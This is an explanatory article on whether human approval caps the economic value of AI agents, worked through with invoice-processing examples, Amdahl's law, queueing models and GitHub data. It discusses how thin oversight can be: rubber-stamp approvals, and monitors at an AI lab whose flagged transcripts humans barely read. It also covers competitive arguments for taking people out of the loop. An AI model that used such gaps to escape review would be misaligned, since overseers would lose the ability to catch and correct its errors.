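# Human review as a limit on the economic value of AI agents

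## What is the argument that human approval caps what AI agents are worth?

An AI agent is software that carries out a task in many steps using tools, such as a browser or an accounting program, with little or no instruction between the steps. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents. Agents make mistakes, some of them expensive to undo, so many businesses require human approval, which means that a person must accept an agent's action or finished work before it takes effect.

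Agents can produce work far faster than people can check it. The argument is that if a person has to approve everything an agent does, the person's pace limits how much the agent is worth. A company that wants machines to take over most of its labour would therefore have to take people out of the process. Most of this is close to arithmetic, but the conclusion that people have to be taken out depends on assumptions that the short version of the argument omits.

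### Five ways to supervise an invoice agent

Suppose a company gets 100 supplier invoices a day by email. An AI agent supervised by a clerk opens each one, identifies the supplier, assigns the cost to an account, drafts an entry for the books and posts it for payment.

Under per-action approval, the agent waits for the clerk's approval before each of those five steps, so the clerk answers 500 requests a day, most of them trivial. Under output review, the agent drafts the whole entry, and the clerk compares 100 drafts with 100 invoices, accepting each draft or sending it back. Under review by exception, the clerk handles only the cases that the system flags or cannot handle, perhaps ten with an unknown supplier or an odd amount, while the other 90 go straight through. In a sampling audit, all 100 go through, and the clerk later checks five at random thoroughly to estimate the overall error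 rate. This will reveal a rising error rate but will probably miss a single bad payment among the other 95. With no review, the clerk learns of a mistake when a supplier complains.

Only per-action approval and output review make every invoice wait for a person. Real products mix the arrangements. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent that drafts invoices but never posts one without a person's approval, which is output review. Adding a new supplier is a dangerous step that needs separate approval, so any supplier record the agent creates stays blocked until a person clears it. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* explains that companies usually confirm a new supplier and its bank account by calling the supplier's finance department, and that in many places a successful audit depends on that call. According to the same overview, whether a supervisor reviews the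 invoice details already depends on settings and on the agent's confidence in its suggestions, so a company could move from output review towards review by exception by changing a setting.

How well review by exception works depends on the rule that picks the exceptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical rule, in which the agent passes a case to a person if its chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a set limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and sends high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or uncertain ones to people. Money sent to a supplier is external and hard to recover, so under a strict reading of these rules, the clerk must review every invoice. Microsoft's own classification has the same effect because it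 treats converting any draft into a purchase invoice as a high-risk action.

Engineers have graded the human role in this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. More recently, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. The agent contacts the "approver" only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent for something consequential, so this role is closer to review by exception than to output review. The observer has activity logs and an emergency off switch.

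*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous than company policy says. A clerk who clicks "accept" 500 times without reading has reviewed nothing, although the record suggests otherwise. It is unclear how many companies require that many approvals. In a July 2026 survey of 518 people for Zapier, 26% approved every action they feasibly could and 30% stepped in only on high-stakes work, but Zapier sells software that routes approvals and has an interest in people reviewing only high-stakes work.

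### The argument in four steps

Stated in full, the argument runs:

1. An agent's work counts only once a person has accepted it.
2. Checking takes human time, and that time does not fall as machines get faster.
3. So review throughput, the number of items a person or team can properly check in a given time, caps output.
4. So replacing labour on a large scale requires removing people from the loop.

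Steps 1 to 3 are coherent. If the clerk needs three minutes to check a draft and works eight hours a day, the clerk can check 160 invoices a day, whether the agent drafts 160 or 16,000. A faster agent only lengthens the queue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* applies the same reasoning when it recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and, when the work exceeds it, slowing the system down, pausing the low-priority agents or adding reviewers. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend the idea to a whole economy and call human verification the binding constraint on its growth.

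Step 2 is an empirical claim, and it is truer of some checks than of others. A better agent doesn't shorten the call to a new supplier, but it could reduce the time people spend reading. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) recommends that agents turn raw evidence such as machine logs into a form that people can understand, which would shorten each check without dropping any. Better agents could therefore reduce the time each review takes, but not necessarily as fast as they increase the amount of work to review.

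Another small gap in the argument is that step 3 limits the number of items, while the conclusion is about what agents are worth. A manager who signs off a month's accounts accepts far more value with one signature than a clerk does with one invoice. A limit on items therefore becomes a limit on value only if checking time grows with the size of what the person checks, which is often true but is an extra assumption.

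Agents spend a lot of time waiting for people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that Claude sessions there are around 80% idle while waiting for human input. SyFI TraceLab at the University of Washington put the human share of the clock time in coding-agent sessions at 91.6%, or 6.8 hours of an average 7.5-hour session. These numbers are weaker evidence for step 3 than they look, because the TraceLab average comes from a few sessions that people left open for days, and the median wait is tiny. An agent may also be waiting when no reviewer is busy, because the person is away or has nothing more to ask for.

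### What the fourth step leaves out

Step 4 does not follow from step 3, as the invoice example shows. Suppose a clerk without an agent needs 12 minutes to enter an invoice. A hundred invoices then take 20 hours, a day's work for two and a half people. If an agent drafts each entry and a clerk checks it in three minutes, they take five hours. The company has replaced three quarters of the labour while a person still approves every invoice. It has not reached the cap, because one clerk could check 160 invoices a day and only 100 arrive.

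One missing premise is that the company wants to save more labour than faster checking allows. To save 99% of the labour instead of 75%, the clerk would have to check each invoice in about seven seconds, which is too little time to do it properly. So the argument has real force against near-total replacement but much less against replacing half or three quarters of the hours in a job. If the aim is to produce more rather than cut staff, somebody must also want the extra output; a company cannot process more invoices than its suppliers send.

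The argument also assumes that *unchecked work is worth having*. Step 1 can be read in two ways. It may mean that agent work has no value until a person has vouched for it, as with accounts that no bank will accept unsigned. In that case step 4 fails, because a company that removed its people would be left with worthless output. Or step 1 may describe a rule that a company or a legislature has imposed and could lift. The output then already exists and could be used without the rule, but lifting the rule is worthwhile only if the extra output is worth more than the losses from errors that the clerk would have caught. The argument needs this second reading, and it needs the gains to exceed the losses.

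The argument also assumes that there is no useful option between having people approve every item and having no people at all. Review by exception and sampling audits are both such options. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* would have people review only those of the agents' proposed lessons that are contested, cross a boundary of authority or carry serious risk. Defenders of step 4 can answer that such arrangements effectively remove people, and practice inside AI companies gives them some support. Pistillo and colleagues report that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of internal agent activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them, at most about one in every million transcripts produced. This is safety monitoring, not acceptance of finished work, but it shows that people can be described as "in the loop" while reviewing very little. Whether step 4 is true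 depends a good deal on whether people who review so few cases count as removed.

The premises so far concern what replacing labour would require. Predicting that companies will do it requires another premise, that *companies that wait lose out to competitors*. Pistillo and colleagues argue that once most of a research process is automated, each further human step removed brings a larger speed-up than the last, so waiting becomes a growing disadvantage, especially among AI companies that expect an early lead to become permanent. Catalini and colleagues add that deploying unverified systems can be "privately rational", since the firm keeps the gain and spreads the risk over everyone else. For the same reason, Catalini told Murray in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that he doubted limits confining AI to assisting people would hold. The premise is much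 weaker where speed is worth little, as when a company has 30 days to pay an invoice and gains nothing from approving it in a millisecond.

### Systems that wait and systems that act

The appeal to competition predates today's agents. In 2011, during a discussion with Jaan Tallinn about the dangers of advanced AI, Holden Karnofsky proposed that such systems could remain tools. His example was Google Maps, which computes and displays the best route but leaves the driving to the user. An agent would compute the same route and then drive it. Karnofsky thought that computing an answer and acting on it could be separated in nearly all software. If so, people can keep the acting for themselves and lose little.

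In 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they would lose a great deal. The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a principle from computer design that when engineers speed up one part of a process, the unchanged parts limit the total gain. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, no improvement to the algorithm can make the firm more than twice as fast. A rival without that person has no such limit. As the software improves, the gain from removing the human grows, and it may eventually be profitable to replace a person with a system that is worse in many respects but much cheaper or faster. Branwen also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to gather and which experiments to run will learn more than one that only answers questions.

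Gwern acknowledges that removing people from the loop has risks. Trading firms that could not keep many people in their loops also struggled to step in when something went wrong, and he cites Knight Capital's losses as an example. He also concedes that law, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". In its strongest form, the argument is that a company that waits for human approval gets a fixed multiple of its old output, while a company that does not wait gains from every new model, so the gap between them grows for as long as models improve.

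High-frequency trading is the most favorable example for the argument, since speed is most of what the customer pays for. But people do seem to supervise agents less as the agents improve, even without pressure from competitors. Anthropic found that among its own staff, human interventions per session with its coding agent fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Part of that drop may reflect fewer occasions to intervene.

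The best-known case for restraint comes from four researchers at the AI company Hugging Face. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reviewed agent products and research and sorted the claimed benefits and risks by the values they affect. They grant that more autonomy can bring more benefit. An agent that needs less guidance can assist with more kinds of task, and an accurate one can make people more efficient. Agents may also improve equity, the relevance of results to each user and, some argue, sustainability. The researchers weigh these benefits against risks to privacy, security and safety that grow as people hand over control, and against errors that cascade through many steps and take time to untangle. They find "no clear benefit" and many foreseeable harms in full autonomy. They would keep semi-autonomous systems, with reliable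 overrides, clear limits on what an agent may do, ways to verify that it stays within them, and people able to say "no".

Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous system as one that writes and runs its own code beyond predefined constraints, whether or not a person approves its actions. An invoice agent that posts payments all day without review, using a fixed set of tools, would fall one level below full autonomy, though they would still expect it to be riskier than a supervised agent. Their position therefore does not commit them to step 1. A company can keep a veto over an agent's actions without making each item wait, and the veto takes almost no human time on days when nobody uses it. In its strongest form, their case is that most of the gain comes from letting agents do more within limits that people set, and that full autonomy puts those limits at risk for a benefit nobody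 has shown.

The power to say "no" is still of little use if the person holding it has stopped paying attention, a problem two of the same researchers took up a year later. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that oversight as companies now practise it makes people worse at overseeing. They say users approve so many prompts that they stop reading them, and lose the skills they would need to check the agent's work properly. Treating expert attention as scarce, they propose that machines first check whatever needs no judgement, that agents present related actions as one batch, and that consequential steps require explicit approval. The paper accepts much of step 2 but still defends human oversight, asking people to approve fewer things with more care.

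## How does review time set a ceiling on output?

Suppose a person needs T minutes to produce an item unaided and R minutes to check one that an agent has drafted. In a day of D minutes, the person can produce D/T items alone or check D/R drafts. If the agent is free and instant and every draft is good enough to accept, output per person rises by a factor of (D/R) ÷ (D/T) = T/R.

The review share, R/T, is the time a person needs to check a piece of work divided by the time they need to do it unaided. The ceiling on output is one divided by the review share. A report that takes 60 minutes to write and six to check has a review share of 10%, so the ceiling is 10 times the unaided output. The clerk in the invoice example needs 12 minutes to enter an invoice and three to check a draft, which gives a review share of 25% and a ceiling of four times. A review share of 1% would give a ceiling of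 100 times.

The formula does not include the agent's speed, so the ceiling rises only if each check takes less time or covers more work. A company that wants the same output in fewer hours saves a fraction 1 − R/T of those hours, or 90% for the reports. Halving the check to three minutes would double the ceiling to 20 but save only another 5% of the original hours. Faster checks are therefore worth more to a company that wants to expand than to one that mainly wants to cut staff.

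The formula assumes that the person checks every item, always has another draft to check, and has a use for all the output. It also assumes that each check takes R minutes however long the queue is, and that it catches every mistake. Finally, it assumes that instructing the agent takes no time, which is rarely true. If the person also spends six minutes explaining each report, the factor falls from 10 to 5. Most of these assumptions make the gain look larger than it would be in practice, so T/R is an upper limit for work in which a person approves each item.

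### The connection with Amdahl's law

Gwern's case against human approval used Amdahl's law, which is closely related to T/R. Amdahl (1967) argued against building computers from many processors working in parallel. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were for managing data, and extra processors could not speed these up because the steps had to run in order. Engineers might halve that share on a dedicated machine but were unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Amdahl concluded that this overhead alone would limit throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate.

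In the modern version of Amdahl's law, making a share f of a job k times faster makes the whole job 1/((1 − f) + f/k) times faster. However large k is, the speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − f). *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2017) gives the example of a program that spends 75% of its time in one function. Even if that function became infinitely fast, the program would run at most four times faster. The same limit applies to the invoice clerk, since the agent removes nine of the 12 minutes, which is also 75%.

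Amdahl's law limits the overall gain most when the agent speeds up only a small part of the job. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, applies the law to chip design, where a change counts only once a responsible reviewer has accepted it. If an agent does 20% of the work twenty times faster, the whole job becomes only 1.235 times faster, and even an infinitely fast agent could not raise that above 1.25.

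Unlike the sequential part of a program in Amdahl's law, checking an agent's draft may be new work. Amdahl's law never predicts a slowdown, because the sequential part is always smaller than the whole program. But an agent makes a person slower when the review time R exceeds T, the time the person would take without the agent. This can happen when a reviewer has to reconstruct the reasoning behind a short, subtle piece of code.

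Amdahl's formula also assumes that stages run one after another, but Wang notes that real workflows overlap. Suppose an agent does the other 54 minutes of the report ten times faster than a person, in 5.4 minutes. If the reviewer waits for each draft, a report takes 11.4 minutes and the gain is 5.3-fold. If the reviewer checks another draft in the meantime, the gain is the full tenfold. An agent that needs an hour per report would give the same gain if the company ran ten copies at once. Agent speed therefore affects how soon a particular report is ready much more than how many reports a person can approve in a day.

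### Drafts that fail

Suppose only a share p of drafts pass review. If failures go back to the agent and each new attempt has the same chance of passing, an accepted item needs 1/p checks on average. The human time per item becomes R/p and the gain becomes pT/R. With p at 80%, the person makes an average of 1.25 checks per report, spends 7.5 minutes on them and produces 8 times as much as before. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) builds its theory of automation on the same expression, but also counts the time to prompt the agent.

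If the person redoes the failures instead, each item takes R minutes to check, and a share 1 − p of items take another T minutes to redo. The gain is T/(R + (1 − p)T). For the 60-minute report with a six-minute check and an 80% success rate, that is 60/(6 + 12), or 3.3 times, and the person spends twice as long redoing failures as checking drafts. The table gives the gain for the same report and check time.

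| Share of drafts that pass | Agent retries until one passes | Person redoes the failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 9.1 |

Making the agent more reliable helps far more when people do the repairs. Raising the pass rate from 80% to 95% doubles the gain in the right-hand column but increases it by less than a fifth in the left-hand column. In both cases, using the agent beats working unaided only if p is greater than R/T, which is 10% here.

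The left-hand column is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that failures are random. An agent often fails on an item because the item is hard, and it is then likely to fail again. Suppose second attempts succeed only 40% of the time and the person redoes whatever is still wrong. The average report then takes 14.4 minutes and the gain is 4.2, much nearer to 3.3 than to 8. The second attempt is still worthwhile, because its chance of success is above the review share.

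Both columns also assume that the person notices every failure. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models what happens when some mistakes get through and come back later as complaints or repairs. In its illustration, a task takes an hour by hand and half an hour to check when AI has drafted it, so T/R is 2. But in 15% of cases an error gets through and eventually takes the team about 2.3 more hours to deal with. The average task then takes 0.85 hours, so output per hour is only 1.18 times what it was by hand. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a sound test. AI saves labour only if checking time plus expected repair time is less than the time to do the task by hand. In this example, a company that recorded only checking time would report a gain of 2 instead of 1.18.

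### Does a bigger job need a longer check?

If a six-minute check could cover an eight-hour day's work instead of an hour's, the ceiling would be 80 hours of work per hour of review instead of 10. Whether that is possible depends on how review time (R) changes as task length (T) grows, and the theorists disagree about this.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that R grows in proportion to T. A job consists of many small decisions, and some fraction are new enough that the agent cannot guess what the person wants. The person must specify those decisions, inspect part of the output and correct mistakes, and the effort for each of these tasks grows with the number of decisions. A better agent lowers the effort per decision, but a job twice as long still takes twice the human effort. Liang calls this result "essentially bookkeeping" because it follows directly from the assumptions.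 Automatic tests or formal proofs could stop the checking from growing with the job, but total effort would still grow in proportion because the person would still have to specify the new decisions. Liang thinks the result is most likely to fail if agents learn what the person wants during the job.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* assumes nearly the opposite, that checking the result of a chain of AI steps takes the same time however many steps it has. A data scientist might have an agent fetch the data, analyse it and draft a report, and then she checks only the report. Each extra step does lower the chance that the whole chain succeeds. In one example, three steps would take a person 39 units of time by hand. Judging each step separately and using AI only where it helps cuts this to 35.4. Handing all three to AI and checking only the last cuts it to 15.6, even though the chain succeeds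 just 26% of the time and the person checks about four attempts on average.

The order of the steps matters too, because only neighbouring steps can share a check. Demirer, Horton and colleagues describe a job with two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that do not. If the two kinds alternate, the cheapest plan uses no AI, but if the suitable steps are next to each other, the cheapest plan is for the agent to do both and the person to check once.

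This theory is weak where it assumes that checking the end of a chain reveals a mistake made at the start, because a report built on the wrong data can look perfectly good. Liang emphasises that the number of checks still grows with the length of the job, and that each extra "nine" of reliability takes about as much engineering as the last. The weakness in this position is that each extra nine also cuts the number of checks roughly tenfold. To keep an 80% chance that everything since the last check is right, a person must check every 2 steps if each step succeeds 90% of the time, every 22 at 99% and every 223 at 99.9%. If a check takes the same time however many steps it covers, human effort can become very small while staying proportional to the size of the job.

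### Waiting for a reviewer

So far we have assumed that the reviewer is always busy. In most offices, work arrives unevenly, and a reviewer who is free at ten o'clock may have a pile of drafts by eleven. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how this affects the ceiling on output.

A reviewer who needs six minutes per draft on average can handle 10 an hour. In a simple queueing model, drafts arrive at random, review times vary randomly around their average, and one person reviews the drafts in order. The mean time from a draft's arrival to its approval, in hours, is one divided by the difference between hourly capacity and hourly arrivals. At 8 drafts an hour, this is 30 minutes, including 24 minutes waiting for review to start. At 9.5 an hour, it is 2 hours. At 10 an hour or more, the delay grows without limit. This happens even at exactly 10 because the reviewer sometimes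 runs out of drafts and cannot make up the idle time later.

An unaided person writes one report an hour, so these arrival rates are also the gains over working alone. Raising the gain from 8 to 9.5 quadruples the delay, and nobody who needs an answer in a predictable time can reach a gain of 10. The delay matters for support cases or medical referrals, where somebody is waiting, but much less for a backlog of old contracts that a company wants to summarise by the end of the year. The reviewer can work through that backlog at full capacity, and no customer minds which contract comes last.

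Variable review times make the delay worse. For a single queue of this kind, Bartolucci and Vivo give the average wait before a review begins as the product of three terms:

u/(1 − u) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here u is the fraction of time the reviewer is busy, and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. If reviews average six minutes and the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is 12 minutes when every review takes the same time, 24 minutes when c is 1, as in the simplest queue, and an hour when c is 2. The wait grows with c because a few very long reviews hold up everything behind them.

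This is why Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI can cut the average time per task and still lengthen the queue. In their example, the AI route saves nine minutes per task on average, but occasional long repairs make its times far more variable. When one task arrives every two hours, tasks wait about 42 minutes under the AI route and 33 under the manual one. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, the AI route has the shorter wait because the manual team is close to overload. The warning is correct, but the effect in this example is slight. These waits don't include the work itself, and counting the nine minutes saved there makes the total times nearly equal even when the team is not busy.

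In the same model, AI can help an overloaded team keep up. If 1.1 tasks arrive each hour and the team can do one by hand, the backlog grows indefinitely. Sending at least 61% of the tasks through the AI route brings the load just below capacity. If the AI route took as much human time per task as the manual one, sending tasks through it would not help, however quickly the AI produced drafts.

When agents produce more than reviewers can clear, the backlog grows. If agents write 12 drafts an hour and reviewers clear 10, the backlog grows by two an hour, or 16 in an eight-hour day. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output where mistakes have severe consequences, shows that if review capacity is constant and the backlog must stay bounded, the share of work admitted to review has to fall as fast as the volume grows. If output doubled every year, people could review only about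 3% of it after five years, even if they had reviewed everything at the start.

In practice, R may change as the queue grows. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate that a reviewer who weighs the harm from a missed error against the harm from delay will check less carefully as the queue lengthens and approve the less risky drafts without reading them. The ceiling then appears to rise, but some of the extra output is work that nobody has properly checked.

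### Several stages, with people at each

A report that one person checks has a short production process, but software passes through several stages. Work that is easy to produce at the first stage is worth little if people at the later stages can't process it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) models this as a chain from lines of code to files, commits (saved sets of changes), pull requests (bundles of changes submitted for review before they join the main program), projects and releases.

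The work that goes into each stage, which they call effective input, is

B·h_p + min(a, φ·h_r)

where "min" means the smaller of the two quantities in brackets, and:

- h_p is the time the developer spends producing output directly;
- B is the factor by which AI multiplies what that time yields, equal to 1 without AI;
- a is the amount of output the developer has the AI generate;
- h_r is the time the developer spends reviewing AI output;
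- φ is the amount of AI output that one unit of review time can clear.

One unit of unaided effort yields one unit of input, so φ equals the T/R ratio. For the 60-minute report with a six-minute check, φ is 10, and a person can review 80 units in eight hours. If the agent has generated 1,000 units, the other 920 add nothing to the stage's input, and if it has generated only 50, the stage gets 50. Time spent producing and time spent reviewing add to the same total, so a stage gets the most input when all of its human time goes to whichever yields more.

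Full automation is the limit as φ goes to infinity. Clearing an amount a takes a/φ of review time, which shrinks towards zero as φ grows. For any finite φ, a stage with no reviewer gets nothing from the AI, however much the AI generates. The second term becomes a, with no human time in it, only in the limit.

The equation therefore already includes the first step of the argument, that AI output is worth nothing until a person has reviewed it. It also has no term for errors. An infinite φ could describe an agent so reliable that its work needs no review, or a company that has stopped reviewing unreliable work. Both count as the same success in the equation, although the second company will discover the errors later.

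Each stage then combines the output of the stage before with its own effective input. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A. If nothing else changes, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

[θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Economists call the share of a gain that survives a stage the pass-through. θ measures how strongly the stage's output depends on what it receives. If a 1% increase in incoming code raises the stage's output by 0.5%, θ is 0.5. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, plentiful code can largely make up for scarce reviewers, but when it is below 1, the shortage of reviewers limits output.

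With σ below 1, ρ is negative, so A^ρ shrinks to zero as A grows. What remains is a limit on the gain at the next stage, even if the supply of code is infinite:

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

At σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.5, the limit is 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26, so unlimited free code raises the output of the next stage by only about 26%. Doubling the code already gives 21%. The limit is very sensitive to σ. With θ unchanged, it is a 100% gain at σ = 0.5 and a 700% gain at σ = 0.75, and there is no limit when σ is 1 or more. The value of 0.5 for θ is only an illustration. When Demirer, Musolff and Yang fitted the model to data on an early coding tool, they got a θ of about 0.75 and a σ near 0.25, which would make the limit a 59% gain.

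The gain shrinks further at each later stage. With the illustrative values, an infinite supply of code raises output by 26% at the next stage, 10% at the one after and under 5% at the third. An agent that produces finished pull requests is worth more than one that speeds up typing by the same factor, because fewer human stages remain to reduce its gain.

### What happens when people change jobs

The ceiling of 10 and the gain of 26% differ mainly because the two calculations make different assumptions about how people can spend their time. The T/R formula assumes that a person who used to write reports can spend the whole day checking them. The pass-through formula assumes that the same people work the same hours at the later stages, even as code piles up there. Demirer, Musolff and Yang call this a significant simplification, which they made because the best allocation of people across all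 the stages has no simple formula.

The gain from free code depends on whether the people who used to write it move to review. Suppose a team spends half its time writing code and half reviewing and integrating it, with σ at 0.25 and θ at 0.5. If code becomes free and unlimited but the amount of human review stays the same, output rises by 26%. If everyone who wrote code becomes a reviewer, and they are as good at it as the existing reviewers, the human input at the second stage doubles. Because code is no longer scarce, this also doubles output, bringing it to 2 × 1.26, or about 2.5 times its original level.

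More generally, if the team previously spent a share θ of its time on the first stage, the gain after everyone moves off that stage is (1 − θ)^(1/(σ − 1)). As σ approaches zero, meaning that extra code is useless without extra people, this becomes 1/(1 − θ), which is Amdahl's law. With fixed staff, there is no gain in that case. Reallocation raises the ceiling a good deal but does not remove it as long as σ is below 1.

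Real teams will fall somewhere between the two results. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that the scarce people are often senior reviewers, expert adjudicators or a few specialists who handle escalated cases, so a company may have idle programmers but too few people qualified to approve their agents' work. Companies can ease this shortage over time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* separates the short run, in which a company can only decide which steps to give to AI, from the long run, in which it can also redraw jobs and the skills they require. If researchers measure pass-through in the first months after a tool arrives, they are likely to understate what the tool allows once companies have retrained people and hired differently.

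People may also use their freed time to do the remaining work better instead of doing more of it. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb study production in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one task done badly lowers the value of all the others. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker spreads the same hours over the remaining ones. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and puts the time into strategy. The lawyer might handle no more cases than before and still produce more value, but this gain would not show up if output were measured by the number of items completed.

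## What happened in software when agents began to outrun reviewers?

Programming is the best place to compare these formulas with experience, because agents already do much of the work and programmers' tools date and record every saved change, review comment and approval. In September 2026, more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

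Two teams of economists have used such records to measure how much of the extra code becomes finished software. Both found that the gain in finished software is much smaller than the gain in code. It is harder to show that this is because reviewers are too few or too slow.

### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers who adopted one of three generations of AI tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code while the developer supervises. Autonomous agents work on a task alone, then submit a pull request.

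The economists matched each adopter with a developer who was active on the same date one year earlier and never adopted the tool. Comparing users directly with non-users would have been misleading, because developers tend to try new tools when they are busy, and by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately. The economists compared each person's weekly output with their own average over the 11 weeks before adoption. The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to the matched developers.

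| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

The last column shows the study's best-known figures, cumulative gains of about 180% in commits but only 30% in releases. These are sums of separate estimates from different groups of people, the first from 2022 and the others from 2025, so they do not describe any one developer's progress. Autonomous agents have no figure for releases because they cannot publish releases themselves.

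The tools probably caused most of the increase in coding. As a check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for two products without AI. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, were more active for only a few weeks. Those who began using Docker, which packages software and may itself make people more productive, settled at 23% more commits, far below the 109% for interactive agents.

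The averages overstate how much extra code reached reviewers because they weight every developer equally. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits, while the most active quarter, who had averaged about 21 commits a week, made 62% more. Weighting each quarter by its number of commits lowers the overall gain to roughly 70%.

The figures for releases are the least certain. They cover only developers who had released something in the 11 weeks before adoption, which was 7% to 25% of adopters, depending on the tool. The results also vary between products. Developers who adopted Claude Code made 29% more releases, while the estimated increases for two other agents were close to zero.

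The table does not show that reviewers are responsible for the decline. Demirer and colleagues did not measure review times, and they counted pull requests when developers opened them, so with interactive agents the drop from 741% more lines to 65% more pull requests happens before a colleague's review. The developer's own checking may explain some of that drop, and so may the wordy code that agents tend to write. A colleague's review can explain only the later drop from 65% to 20%, and planning, testing and launching a release could explain part of that too. A developer who works alone on a public project may have no reviewer.

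The previous section's elasticity of substitution, 0.25, comes from fitting the production model to the autocomplete figures alone. The model fits those figures well, predicting 9% more releases where the economists measured 10%, but they call it "highly stylized" and treat the result as suggestive. The model underestimates the gains from interactive agents, probably because agents also help with later stages, such as assembling pull requests. If agents only sped up the writing of code, the same elasticity would imply 32% more commits and 9% more releases, but the measured gains were 109% and 20%.

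A later version of the study reportedly covers more than 500,000 developers. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, gives that version's main results as 240% for commits, 80% for projects and 30% for releases. If these numbers are right, the gap between code written and software released has grown.

### New apps with few users

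Released software may go unused, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used more of it. They tracked new products on four marketplaces. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. After a long decline, new apps on Google Play recovered from 42,000 a month to about 60,000. The flow of new products did not accelerate on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

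Total use of the new products did not rise on any of the marketplaces where the economists could track it. They added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps attracted in their first three months. The totals were about the same in 2025 as in 2024 on Apple's and Google's stores, and continued an earlier decline on Chrome. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. If the extra apps had benefited people by suiting their tastes better than the old ones, without raising total use, more of the new apps should have found at least a small audience.

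Review cannot easily explain this result, since these apps had already reached the store. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the additional apps were poor or people had no time or means to discover them. Either way, approving code faster would have produced more apps that few people used.

### Finished work inside companies

Most commercial software never appears on a public site. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The records include code, calendars and entries in Jira, a program where teams list their tasks as "issues". A team marks an issue as resolved once the work is running in the live product, so resolved issues are a reasonable measure of finished work.

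Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them late or not at all, before and after adoption. This comparison shows the tools' effect if the two groups would have changed in similar ways without them. The economists argue that this is plausible because how quickly a firm buys a tool depends largely on pilots and on security and legal checks, which have little to do with how fast the firm is growing.

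The paper appeared in August 2026, and a revision with newer data followed on 14 November. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the revised results, while Pipeline Mag gives the August figures on code review.

| Effect of adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
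| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved issues | no significant change | +14%, borderline |
| Review time | +49% | +56% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |

These gains in code are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because they are averages over a whole firm, including people who rarely use the agents. Earlier AI assistants, which only suggest code, had little effect on finished work in either version.

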